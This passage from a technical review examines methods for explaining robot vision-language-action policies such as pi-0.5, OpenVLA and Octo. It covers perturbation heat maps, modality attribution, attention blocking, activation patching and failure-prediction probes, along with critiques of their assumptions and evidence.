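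Policies such as OpenVLA output movements as tokens, so the target scores for text also work for them. Others, such as pi-0.5, output continuous numbers. Zhang and colleagues used pi-0.5 to control a simulated arm. Each movement was eight numbers, seven for the joint angles and one to open or close the gripper. One call returned an action chunk of 16 movements, or 128 numbers. The robot carried out the first eight movements in 0.4 seconds, discarded the rest and called the policy again.

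Pi-0.5 generates its chunks by flow matching, which turns random numbers into a movement step by step. During training, as *Self-Correcting VLA* (2026) sets out, the software mixes a random chunk x₀ with a demonstrated chunk x₁:

xₜ = t x₁ + (1 − t) x₀

The network receives the mixture and the robot's observation, and learns to predict the direction from x₀ to x₁. To act, the policy draws a new x₀ and follows the predicted directions in small steps. The earlier policy pi-0 takes ten steps. Diffusion policies, which similarly start from random numbers and remove noise from them, take 10 to 100 steps, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026).

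These methods suit robots because their tasks often have several good solutions. A robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and a network that learned only the average of the demonstrations would drive straight into it. Because the methods start from a random point, the same picture can lead to a left turn on one call and a right turn on the next.

Such a policy does make some movements more probable than others, but the probability of a particular movement is hard to compute. *CUPID* (2025), which traces a robot's behaviour back to its training examples, needed this probability for diffusion policies. It tried the network's denoising error as a substitute, but this worked poorly, because the examples ranked as influential rarely resembled the situation being explained. For pi-0, *ATHENA* (2026) uses a different substitute. Most attributions for movement avoid the problem by measuring how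 much the movement itself changes.

### Choosing a distance

Suppose the robot is about to move its open gripper 3 cm left and 4 cm down. Someone hides three parts of the picture in turn. When the cup is hidden, the gripper moves straight down 4 cm. When the gripper's fingers are hidden, the path stays the same but the gripper closes. When the edge of the table is hidden, the gripper moves 7 cm left and only 1 cm down.

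The table shows how much each of these changes counts under four target scores. The gripper command is 0 for open and 1 for closed. The scaled version divides each component by its typical spread in the training data, assumed here to be 3 cm for distances and 0.5 for the gripper.

| Target score | Cup hidden | Fingers hidden | Table edge hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the left | 3 | 0 | 4 |
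| Squared change, unscaled | 9 | 1 | 25 |
| Squared change, scaled | 1 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Distance along the original direction | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |

Any of the three regions can rank as the most important, depending on the row. The unscaled sum also depends on the units. If the software recorded distances in millimetres, the gripper command would hardly affect the sum.

The last row resembles the target score in *STAR* (2026). *STAR* averages the movements in a chunk, holds the direction of that average fixed, and computes a gradient with respect to the pixels. The gradient shows which pixels support that direction. The score doesn't reflect deviations at right angles to it, such as the one caused by hiding the table edge, and averaging cancels a move to the left followed by an equal move to the right. *STAR* reports that gradients computed with this score were often weak on the object the policy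 had to handle, or scattered over the robot and the background.

A squared change measures how much a predicted movement shifts, but not in which direction. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) changed the instructions given to robot policies and measured the squared change in their predicted movements. Random sentences generally produced larger changes than naming a different object in the scene. Although the policies were sensitive to the words, they still tended to go for the original object. A large value therefore shows that an input affects the movement, but not that the policy uses it correctly.

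One must also choose which movements in the chunk to include. A squared change over all 16 would count eight that the robot never carries out. A single movement can be the target, but its attention weights will not isolate its causes. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a diagnostic study of such policies, found nearly identical attention for all ten movements in a chunk from pi-0.5, because the movements exchange information while the policy generates them. The study therefore treats the chunk as one coupled block.

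### The Interventional Significance Score

Zhang and colleagues presented the Interventional Significance Score (ISS) at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It adapts RISE, which averages a classifier's score over randomly masked pictures, to policies whose output is a movement:

1. Run the policy on the intact camera pictures V and record its action a*.
2. Make N coarse random masks, in the manner of RISE. A mask m is 1 where the picture stays visible and 0 where it does not.
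3. For each mask, replace the hidden regions with a blurred copy of the picture, and run the policy again to get an action âₖ.
4. Compute the squared change in action, δₖ = ‖âₖ − a*‖².
5. Give each location the average change over the masks that hide it.

If p is the probability that a location stays visible, the last step is:

S = (1 / (N(1 − p))) × Σₖ δₖ (1 − mₖ)

RISE rates a pixel as important if the score is high when the pixel is visible, whereas ISS does so if the action changes when the pixel is hidden. As in RISE, an irrelevant region does not score zero. If hiding a cup produces a squared change of 4 in the action and the masks hide each region half the time, an empty stretch of table still scores 2, because half of the masks that hide the table also hide the cup. Zhang and colleagues accept this because they use the scores only to rank regions.

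They also prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be correct on average over many sets of masks. With a single set of 100 masks, chance can still distort a score, because the formula divides by the expected number of masks that hide a location rather than the actual number. If the expected number is 70 but the masks happen to hide the location 77 times, its score comes out about 10% too high. The proof also does not establish whether blurring a region is a fair substitute for removing it, which was already a difficulty with image classifiers.

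The choice of settings is hard to defend. Zhang and colleagues compared 50, 100, 150 and 200 masks and five values of p, and chose 100 masks and p = 0.3 because masked pictures changed the policy's actions least with those settings. This suggests that the masks disturb the policy little, but it does not show that 100 masks are enough for a stable map. The paper also defines p inconsistently, as the share kept in one passage and the share masked in another. If p is the share kept, a value of 0.3 means a much blurrier picture.

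### Why squared error can replace KL divergence

In theory, ISS measures how far the policy's whole distribution of actions shifts when part of the input is missing. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from one distribution, P, to another, Q, which is the average of log P(a) − log Q(a) over actions a drawn from P. Zhang and colleagues replace this divergence with the squared change in action, assuming that both distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same fixed variance σ².

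For a single number with mean μ₁ under P and μ₂ under Q, the density of a Gaussian is a constant times exp(−(a − μ)² / 2σ²). The constant depends only on σ, so it cancels:

log P(a) − log Q(a) = [(a − μ₂)² − (a − μ₁)²] / 2σ²

Now average over actions drawn from P. The term (a − μ₁)² averages σ², by the definition of variance. The term (a − μ₂)² averages σ² + (μ₁ − μ₂)², because the actions scatter around μ₁ and μ₁ itself lies some distance from μ₂. The two σ² terms cancel, which leaves:

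KL = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2σ²

For a movement with several independent components of equal variance, the divergence is the sum of the components' contributions, ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / 2σ². With σ = 1 cm, a shift of 2 cm gives a divergence of 2, and a shift of 4 cm gives 8. Since σ is the same for every mask, ranking regions by squared change gives the same order as ranking them by divergence.

Both parts of the assumption matter. If hiding the cup leaves the mean unchanged but doubles the spread from 1 cm to 2 cm, the divergence is 0.32 but the squared change in the mean is 0. A map based on the squared change would not show that the policy had become less certain.

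### An obstacle that leaves no trace

The other half of the assumption, that the actions follow a single bell curve, fails when a policy has two good options. For example, a policy might steer to −1 (left of an obstacle) or +1 (right of it) with equal probability, giving a mean action of 0. If someone hides the obstacle from the policy, it drives straight ahead, and the mean action is still 0. A map based on the squared change in the mean would therefore leave the obstacle blank, even though the robot now drives into it. With a spread of 0.1 around each option, the true divergence is about 49.

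In practice ISS compares single actions, not means, so the result depends on how the software handles the random starting numbers. Suppose it draws new ones for every call. Hiding the obstacle changes the action from −1 or +1 to 0, a squared change of 1. Hiding an irrelevant corner of the picture leaves the policy choosing a side at random, so half the time it picks the other side, a squared change of 4. The average squared change for the corner is therefore 2, which ranks it above the obstacle.

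Using the same starting numbers in every run fixes this, because the corner then scores 0 and the obstacle 1. But the map then explains only one draw, and hiding a faint shadow might flip that draw from left to right and score 4, even if half of all draws still go left. A fuller explanation would take many draws for each masked picture and compare how often the robot goes left, right and straight ahead. With 20 draws and 100 masks, one map would require 2,000 runs of the policy.

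Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose, as future work, versions of ISS that treat each option separately. They argue that in the tasks they studied, the policy follows one dominant course in a given scene, and they support this with the gripper's paths in four tasks. That assumption is reasonable for closing a jar, but less so for an instruction such as "pick up a cup" when there are two cups on the table.

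### Do the maps predict success?

To turn a map into a single number, Zhang and colleagues divide each picture into three kinds of region. The robot's arm and gripper are "action-critical", the objects and surfaces that the task needs are "support", and everything else, such as walls, reflections and distracting objects, is "nuisance". The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the share of the most important locations that lie in nuisance regions:

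NMR = |top locations ∩ nuisance regions| / |top locations|

In the version called NMR@10, the top locations are the highest-ranked ones that together hold 10% of the map's total. A ratio of 0.3 means that 30% of these locations are in the background.

The researchers trained pi-0.5 on 3,600 demonstrations of 18 tasks and tested it in simulation on those tasks and 23 new ones. It succeeded in 59% of attempts on the familiar tasks and 24% on the new ones. Across all tasks, a higher NMR@10 went with a lower success rate (correlation −0.77). They report a negative correlation at all five cut-offs they tried, from 1% to 20%, with the strongest at 10%.

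The correlation is based on 205 points, each covering 25 attempts at one task under one of five random seeds. Success rates on the familiar tasks barely differ between seeds, so the points are closer to 41 independent observations than to 205.

Task difficulty could also explain part of the correlation. Among the familiar tasks, the policy always succeeded at taking meat off a grill and never at putting a ring on a square peg. Placing the ring requires precision, whichever parts of the image the policy uses. A peg also covers few pixels, so a coarse mask can't hide it without hiding some background, which may raise the NMR. The new tasks probably had lower success rates and less familiar scenes, which could produce a correlation even if no failure came from relying on the background. The correlation compares tasks carried out by one policy, although Zhang and colleagues summarise it for lay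 readers as a comparison between robots. Comparing several policies on the same task, or successful and failed attempts at it, would remove most of the influence of difficulty.

What counts as nuisance is also debatable. The arm counts as relevant, so a policy could have an NMR of 0 even if it ignored the cup and replayed a memorised movement based on the position of its arm. A blue cup beside the red one counts as a distraction, but a policy may need to look at both cups to follow the instruction "put the red cup on the plate".

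NMR also requires an outline of every region in every picture. The simulator supplies exact outlines, but on a real robot they would have to come from a segmentation model, whose errors would directly affect the ratio. The ratio can also vary between cameras. When Zhang and colleagues altered the background while the robot closed a jar, NMR@10 ranged from 0.02 to 0.15 for the wrist camera and from 0.24 to 0.56 for the front camera.

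### ISS compared with attention

Zhang and colleagues compared ISS with two maps that need only one run of the model. One adds up the attention each image patch receives, and the other uses the length of each patch's vector, on the theory that longer vectors have more influence. They altered the background in 1,000 episodes by adding texture, warping it or blurring random patches. A faithful map should change more when the action changes more.

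The correlation between the two changes was 0.64 to 0.78 for ISS, depending on the alteration, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for attention and 0.33 to 0.47 for vector length. The test favours ISS because ISS is itself computed from changes in action, and the blurred patches were made in the same way as its masks. The attention map was also a weak baseline because it came from the last layer of the image encoder, before the image is combined with the instruction. It therefore can't show which parts of the image the policy relies on when someone asks for the red cup. Attention in the later layers that produce the movement might have done better.

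In a second test they added noise to the background and selected the 200 episodes in which the action changed least. All three maps stayed nearly the same, with similarities of 0.995 for ISS, 0.959 for attention and 0.999 for vector length (1 means identical). Such stability is easy to achieve, since a map that did not depend on the policy at all would score 1.

ISS is much slower. One action took 0.079 seconds and one explanation 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long. The explanation takes less than 100 times as long because the graphics processor handles many masked pictures at once. Doubling the number of masks doubles the time. The robot calls its policy every 0.4 seconds, so it would make about 13 calls before one map was ready. A 20-second rollout has 50 calls, and explaining them all would take more than four minutes. The software can explain only every few frames and interpolate between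 the maps, but Zhang and colleagues still recommend ISS only for analysis after the rollout.

### Grad-CAM without a class

Gradient methods are faster, but they need a differentiable number to start from. *Beyond performance* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2025) adapted Grad-CAM to Octo, an openly available robot policy. In Octo, a small convolutional network processes each camera picture, a transformer combines the result with the instruction, and an action head turns the transformer's output vectors, called readout tokens, into a movement. Grad-CAM normally weights each channel of the convolutional network by the gradient of a class score. Kube and colleagues replaced the class score with the sum of all the numbers in the readout tokens. They left out the action head because they had no well-trained one for their simulated scenes, so the map explains that sum rather than a movement.

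The meaning of the sum is also unclear. If hiding the cup raises one readout number by 2 and lowers another by 2, the sum stays the same, although the action head may respond strongly to both changes. Grad-CAM also loses its justification for discarding negative values, because a lower sum is not evidence against anything. Reversing the sign of a readout number and of the action head weights that use it could even change the map without changing the robot's movement at all.

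The maps do depend on what the transformer learned. When Kube and colleagues randomised its weights, most maps went blank and the rest showed noise. In a photograph of a real, tidy kitchen scene, the map highlighted the eggplant when the instruction was to grab it, and the space beside a pot when the instruction was to put a can there. In a cluttered scene, the instruction changed the map much less.

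They used the maps to investigate why neither Octo-base nor the smaller Octo-small could solve a simple task in simulation, such as touching an object of a named colour. Training new action heads in about 50 different set-ups did not help. The heads did learn a simple version of the task when they received the object's exact position instead of Octo's output, so the problem was probably in that output.

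The maps suggested a different cause for each version. In Octo-base, the convolutional network highlighted irrelevant parts of the simulated scenes, which Kube and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Octo-small highlighted the objects and the gripper, but its maps stayed the same whichever object the instruction named. These hypotheses are useful because they imply different repairs. Octo-base would need its image network retrained, and Octo-small would need a better link between words and pictures. Kube and colleagues did not try the repairs, and their evidence is a set of example pictures. They also suggest that an odd map may reflect a flaw in the model. That may be true, but anyone who always reads odd maps this way can never find a fault in the explanation method.

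### Predicting failure from inside the policy

Another test of an internal signal is whether it predicts that the robot will fail. Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared two kinds of signal in pi-0.5 on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. One summarised the attention on image patches over an episode. The other came from probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The simplest probe computes w · z + b from the activations z, with learned numbers w and b, as in *Progress Probes P²* (2026). Yang and Mokalla trained probes to identify the direction of the next movement and the state of the gripper, and used the probes' confidence to predict failure.

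The confidence of the direction probes predicted failure best. Attention summaries also predicted it, and gripper probes did less well. As a control, the researchers trained probes on random labels. The comparison indicated that the signal depended on real direction labels and was not just a general property of the activations.

More specific attention measures can separate successful episodes from failed ones well. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) measured how strongly one head attended to the target object early in 80 episodes, 44 of them successful. This measure had an AUC of 0.89, which is the chance that a random success has a higher value than a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Attention to the place where the object would go later had an AUC of only 0.55, which suggests that the useful signal was attention to the right thing rather than concentrated attention in general. But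 80 episodes is a small sample, and low attention may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause, for instance when the target is hard to see.

A policy's confidence in its actions does not necessarily predict whether it will fail. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) found that the probabilities OpenVLA gave its action tokens predicted failure no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.45. After the policy was retrained on successful and failed rollouts, the same measure reached 0.73, while probes on the original policy reached 0.61 to 0.64. The retrained policy's advantage over a linear probe was not statistically conclusive, and it completed slightly fewer tasks than the original (55% versus 58%).

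Predicting failure differs from explaining a movement. Zhang and colleagues object that a probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the policy uses it. Many detectors also discard the information a heat map needs. The one in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) averages all the patches from each camera before passing them to its probe, so it can give a failure score and name one of ten types of failure, but it can't point to a place in the image. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, by Park, Li and colleagues, addresses a related loss of detail in time. Detectors often learn from labels that mark every moment of a failed rollout as a failure, which obscures when things went wrong. A detector that found the right moment would make slow maps more practical, because someone could compute ISS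 for a few suspicious movements instead of the whole rollout.

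## When the inputs are images, words and body state together

The robot in the cup example receives two pictures, a sentence and a list of joint positions. To find out which input a movement depends on most, one has to remove each in turn and compare the effects. But pictures, words and joint positions have no common unit, so the answer depends on how much each removal takes away.

### Removals of unequal strength

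Suppose that a slight blur of the front camera image shifts the robot's next movement by 1 cm, and replacing the image with a black one shifts it by 5 cm. Erasing the word "red" from the instruction shifts the movement by 2 cm, and erasing the whole instruction shifts it by 4 cm. For the same policy, language then seems to matter more than vision if we compare the blur with the missing word, but less if we compare the black image with the empty instruction.

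A natural replacement for the joint positions is their average over the training data. If the arm is near its average pose, replacing them changes almost nothing, so the joints appear irrelevant, just as a black reference image gives black pixels no attribution.

The choice of removal visibly affects real models. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) reports three measurements of how much LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures, relies on each input. LXMERT answers 72.5% of the questions correctly when it has both the picture and the text.

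| Measurement | Picture | Question | Question's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy points lost when the input is deleted | 41.5 | 64.5 | 61% |
| Perceptual Score, which swaps in a random picture or question | 32.5 | 41.6 | 56% |
| MM-SHAP, which masks words and patches | 48.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

According to Parcalabescu and Frank, the deletion result reflects the task more than the model. A model given only the question "How many…?" can still guess a number, such as "two", but a model given only the picture has no information about what is being asked.

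They also object to measuring importance by accuracy. Suppose a model correctly answers no when asked whether a caption about a cat fits a photograph of a dog. Without the photograph, it will probably still answer no. Its accuracy then stays the same, so the photograph gets no importance even if the model had used it. Accuracy also misses cases where a model relied on the photograph but misread it.

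MM-SHAP therefore explains the model's output score, whether or not the answer is right. It estimates a Shapley value φ for every word and image patch, and adds up their sizes within each modality:

text share = Σ_words |φ| / (Σ_words |φ| + Σ_patches |φ|)

If two words have values of 0.3 and −0.2, and two patches have 0.4 and 0.1, the absolute values sum to 0.5 for each modality, so the text share is 50%. On a benchmark of captions with one altered phrase, the average text share was 42% for LXMERT, 51% for CLIP and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF. This contradicts earlier claims that such models all rely more on the same modality.

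However, MM-SHAP does not remove words and patches in equivalent ways, because it replaces words with a mask token and patches with black. ALBEF learned to fill in masked words during training, so it has seen mask tokens but may not have seen black patches. MM-SHAP also has sampling error, because it uses only 2p + 1 combinations of p parts, or about 81 model calls for a typical caption and picture. A part with no influence gets a small positive or negative value by chance, and because MM-SHAP ignores the signs, these errors add up instead of cancelling. Parcalabescu and Frank use roughly as many patches as words, so the errors pull the text share towards 50%.

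### Interactions between two inputs

Even a perfectly measured share leaves out whether the inputs work together. For two inputs A and B, the interaction is:

I = f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(∅)

Here f(AB) is the target score with both inputs, f(A) and f(B) are the scores with A alone and B alone, and f(∅) is the score with neither. In the three cases below, the score is 1 if the robot reaches for the right cup every time.

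| Case | f(AB) | f(A) | f(B) | f(∅) | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and instruction are both needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Each input contributes half by itself | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either of two cameras is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

Only the interaction distinguishes the three cases. Removing A from the complete input lowers the score by A's Shapley value plus half the interaction, which is 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively. The joint readings and a camera view of the arm are probably like the two cameras, because both show where the arm is, so removing only one of them may change the score little.

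The interaction also depends on the target score. Suppose that removing the picture shifts the gripper 3 cm to the left, removing the instruction does the same, and removing both shifts it 6 cm. The shifts add up exactly, so picture and instruction do not interact in their effect on the movement. But the squared changes are 9, 9 and 36, which gives an interaction of 0 − 9 − 9 + 36 = 18. A map based on squared changes can therefore show an interaction that is absent from the movement itself.

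Testing every combination of present and absent inputs takes four runs of the policy for two inputs, and eight for pictures, words and joint positions together. The interaction between any two of these three may depend on whether the third is present.

### Does the model need to combine its inputs?

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, developed a test called EMAP, short for empirical multimodally-additive projection. It replaces a model's scores with the closest scores that a sum of a text-only model and an image-only model could produce, and checks whether accuracy drops. The procedure for N pairs of text and image is:

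1. Run the model on every text with every image, including combinations that do not belong together.
2. For each text, average the scores over all the images.
3. For each image, average the scores over all the texts.
4. For each original pair, add the text's average and the image's average, and subtract the average of all the scores.

Suppose a model is asked "Is the cup red?" and "Is the cup blue?" about a picture of a red cup and a picture of a blue cup. A good model gives "yes" a score of 1 for the two matching combinations and 0 for the other two. The average score is then 0.5 for each question and each picture, so EMAP gives all four combinations 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. This removes the model's ability to answer, which came entirely from combining the question with the picture.

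On artificial data that required such combinations, EMAP reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0, a set of picture questions designed to require both inputs. Always giving the most common answer would score 23.4%, so text and picture also provided some information separately.

Hessel and Lee then tested seven tasks not designed this way, most of which involved classifying social media posts. In many cases, removing the interactions caused little or no loss of accuracy. This held even where a model able to combine inputs had outperformed a simple additive one, so a higher score does not prove that such a model is combining its inputs.

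EMAP uses only real texts and images, so it needs no blank picture or mask token, though mismatched pairs can still differ from those the model was trained on. It takes N² model calls for N examples, or 250,000 for 500. It describes a whole dataset, so it cannot explain a single answer.

The same idea can be used to test the robot without blank inputs. The first scene has a red cup on the left and a blue one on the right, and the second scene swaps them. The robot gets the "red" and "blue" instructions in both scenes, and the target score is the distance the gripper moves to the left. In the first scene, a policy that follows the instructions moves 3 cm left for "red" and 3 cm right for "blue". In the second, it does the reverse. The interaction is 3 − (−3) − (−3) + 3 = 12. It is 0 for a policy that always goes for the red cup, and also for one that always goes left.

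### How much robot policies need the instruction

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, compared policies' success rates with the correct instruction and with an empty one. They used the LIBERO simulations, which group tasks into sets. In the Object set, the robot picks up various objects, and the scene often indicates which task to do. In the Goal set, the scene stays the same while the goal changes.

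| Policy | Object: correct | Object: empty | Goal: correct | Goal: empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi-0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0% |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly relies on language for the Object tasks but nearly always fails the Goal tasks without it, so it would be wrong to conclude that vision matters more than language in general. How much the instruction matters depends on what the image already determines, and a fixed percentage for each modality cannot express this interaction.

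Grant and colleagues drew a much stronger conclusion in an earlier version of the study. Based on more than 25,000 rollouts with three models, only two of which take instructions, they wrote that "vision completely dominates language" and reported that policies did as well with empty prompts as with correct ones. The current figures for pi-0.5 contradict this, so the earlier claim should not be used as evidence that policies ignore language. The newer figures are also limited, because all 50 attempts at a task in the pi-0.5 tests began from the same arrangement of objects.

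Another policy, SmolVLA, fell from 89.2% to 0% success on the Object tasks with an empty prompt. In a small test, it also failed all 12 attempts with a single token or an irrelevant prompt. Other policies managed some of the same tasks without an instruction, so the scene may not be the problem. An unfamiliar prompt may disrupt this policy, as black squares disrupted image classifiers.

A model can also need an instruction without understanding it. When Grant and colleagues told pi-0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. A leave-one-out test would correctly rate the instruction's words as important in many scenes, even though the word "not" had no visible effect.

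Grant and colleagues connect their results with two robustness benchmarks, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, and cite a fall in success from 97% to 0% after small shifts in position. A policy that relies heavily on vision can still fail this way if it uses the images badly.

### Blocking the routes between modalities

*VLA-Trace* removed connections inside the policy instead of inputs. A policy such as pi-0.5 first processes the picture and the words, using attention to pass information between them. It then generates a movement, using attention again to draw on the results. The study blocked attention at one stage or the other and measured success over 200 rollouts per set of tasks. The last row gives the empty-prompt results from Grant and colleagues for comparison.

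| Change to pi-0.5 | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Movement cannot draw on the words | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Picture and words cannot exchange information | 0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| Both blocks together | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |
| Movement cannot draw on the picture | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Empty prompt instead of any block | 56.6% | 5.8% | 55.0% | 31.6% |

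With only the words blocked, pi-0.5 still solved 96.5% of the Goal tasks, perhaps because the positions that hold the picture already contained information from the words. With both blocks in place, success fell to 10.5%. The four task sets rank in the same order under both blocks as they do with an empty prompt, although the two studies used different interventions. This agreement is good evidence that pi-0.5 uses language and needs it most when the scene leaves the goal open.

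In the LIBERO-10 column, which covers longer tasks, the separate effects do not add up. One block alone lowers the score by 54.5 percentage points and the other by 93.5, but both together lower it by only 22. The interaction formula gives 93.5 − 39 − 0 + 71.5 = 126 points, compared with −1.5 on the Goal tasks. One possible reason for the LIBERO-10 result is that words processed without the picture disrupt the movement, and blocking those words removes the disruption.

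OpenVLA gave a different result. Blocking the movement's access to the words reduced success to 0% on all four sets, and blocking its access to the picture reduced success to between 1% and 44%. In OpenVLA's input, the picture comes before the prompt, so the prompt's positions can collect information from the picture, and blocking them blocks that information too. The result therefore doesn't show that OpenVLA relies more on language than on vision. An attention map that adds up weights by modality has the same weakness.

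*VLA-Trace* also altered the images. Painting background over the target object lowered pi-0.5's score by an average of 76 points. OpenVLA's score fell by 48 points when the object was hidden and by 69 when the robot was hidden, so it depends heavily on the robot being visible. None of these experiments altered the joint readings, so they don't show how much those readings contribute to a policy's performance.

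### Replacing internal activations

Input attribution cannot distinguish a policy that does not encode an instruction from one that encodes it but does not use it. Grant and colleagues found that a simple probe could identify the type of prompt from late-layer activations with more than 99% accuracy, even in policies whose behaviour barely changed with the prompt. Testing whether a policy uses this information requires changing the activations and observing the result.

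Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a policy's error in predicting a demonstrated movement rises from 0.10 to 0.30 when "left" becomes "right" in the instruction. A researcher runs the policy again with "right", but replaces the activations at one layer with those recorded with "left". If the error falls to 0.20, that layer carries information that reverses half of the increase.

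*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) used this approach on pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.7, with 10,000 moments from LIBERO-10 demonstrations. The instructions contained synonyms, more general words, reversed directions or objects absent from the scene, or were empty. Patching every layer separately is expensive, so the study mostly used a linear approximation called attribution patching:

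effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupt) · ∇M

Here a_clean and a_corrupt are a layer's activations with the original and altered instructions, and ∇M is the gradient of the error at a_corrupt. This is close to gradient times input, applied inside the network, and it has the same weakness when changes are large.

The approximation agreed closely with actual patching for GR00T (correlation 0.95) but not for pi-0.5 (0.09), where it also got the sign wrong for reversed directions. This affects one of the study's main contrasts, that pi-0.5 responds more to changes of verb and GR00T more to changes of noun. The GR00T result is reasonably well supported, but the pi-0.5 result rests on an approximation that the study itself found unreliable for that model.

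In GR00T, naming an object that was not in the scene had almost the same effect as replacing the noun with a synonym. This suggests that the policy responds to a change of noun but is little affected by the noun's meaning. But the study compared every prediction with the original demonstration and ran no rollouts. A policy that correctly followed a changed instruction to turn right would be scored as making an error, so a large effect is not evidence that the policy understood the instruction.

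The paper describes its results as confirming the March 2026 version of the study by Grant and colleagues, which reported that policies rely almost entirely on vision. But both of the paper's policies reacted strongly to empty instructions, which fits the later figures better.

Grant and colleagues inserted activations from one task into complete rollouts of another. In simulation, pi-0.5 nearly always followed the path of the task that supplied the activations. On a real arm, activations recorded during block stacking made the arm go through the stacking task in all 26 attempts, although the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. Random activations of the same size never had this effect. When the researchers moved the objects by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the old coordinates in all 50 trials.

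They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to positions in the workspace. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the inserted activations replaced those of the last two of the 18 layers that generate movement. Overwriting activations so close to the output is close to replaying the recorded movements, and a replay would go to the old coordinates whatever the policy had learned. Without the insertion, the policy went to the displaced object.

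A more informative experiment changed activations at the positions of the instruction, long before the movement. When no instruction was given, these changes restored the choice of goal in four of five policies, while random changes and changes taken from the wrong task did not. This shows that a particular internal signal is enough to produce the choice, whereas masking words could show only that the choice depends on the instruction.

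Inserting activations into a network can also take it outside its normal range. At one layer, only 0.4% of the inserted activations fell within the range that covers 95% of natural ones. Random activations were at least as unusual but did not make the network perform the other task, so unusualness alone does not explain the result. Each experiment of this type still needs such a control.

Grant and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which are meant to make activations readable. A sparse autoencoder represents each activation as a combination of a few entries, here 64, from a large learned dictionary. Some entries correspond to an object or a type of motion, and researchers can remove one to see what the robot does. Removing a single entry had no effect in 28% to 92% of tests, depending on the policy, possibly because several entries carry the same information, as the two cameras do.

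Replacing a policy's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them can itself disable the policy. In the original OpenVLA, the autoencoders reproduced 87% to 96% of the variation in the activations, but substituting their output reduced success to 0% at every layer except the last. A small error can make the model choose the wrong one of the 256 bins for a component of the movement, and the errors accumulate over the seven tokens that make up one movement.

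## When the evidence lies in earlier observations

A robot arm policy such as pi-0.5 decides from its current pictures, whereas a navigation agent also relies on what it saw earlier. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* gives the example of an agent that has to "walk past the pool table, then stop in front of the television". When the agent decides to stop, the television may be visible in a recent view but not in the current one. Older views still show the pool table, which no longer matters.

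How an explanation can cover earlier observations depends on how the agent stores them. Many older agents compress what they have seen and read into a single vector, called the state, and update it at every step. Agents built on VLMs usually keep a selection of earlier pictures and process them again for each decision. NaVIDA, for example, samples eight past frames spread evenly over the route, according to *MOON* (2026). Each stored picture can have its own heat map, but a state vector has no pixels, so explaining its influence means tracing it back to earlier inputs.

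In an early test of memory use, Greydanus and colleagues shrank their Atari agents' memory vector by 1% and recorded how much the output changed. By this measure, memory mattered most in Pong and Breakout just before the ball hit the paddle. They called this preliminary because the agents may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The test also doesn't show which earlier screen mattered. Two later measures use gradients to address this. *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (2025) combines the gradients for all past observations into one number that measures how far back a policy depends on them. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) estimates the relative influence of each past observation, averaged over many runs.

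### Erasing a word that the agent has already read

Deletion tests can also mislead when an agent has a memory. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an instruction that begins "Go to the living room". If someone erases "living" at the second step, the decision may stay the same because the agent's state already contains the word from the first step. The word then looks unimportant even if the decision depended on it.

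Erasing the word from the start creates a different problem. Without "living", the agent may walk into another room, and its decision at step 5 may then differ only because it sees something else. Chen and colleagues avoid both problems by controlling the route:

1. Run the agent with the full instruction and record its actions.
2. Compute an attribution over the words for the decision at step t.
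3. Return to the start and erase the k highest-ranked words.
4. Run the agent with the altered instruction, but force it to take the recorded actions until it reaches step t.
5. Compare its decision there with the original one.

Because the agent follows the same route, it sees the same views, and any difference at step t comes from the erased words. Suppose it first gave the left doorway a probability of 0.8. If erasing the words lowers that probability to 0.3 and makes the right doorway the most likely choice, the comprehensiveness is 0.5 and the decision has flipped. Chen and colleagues also ran the opposite test, keeping only the highest-ranked words.

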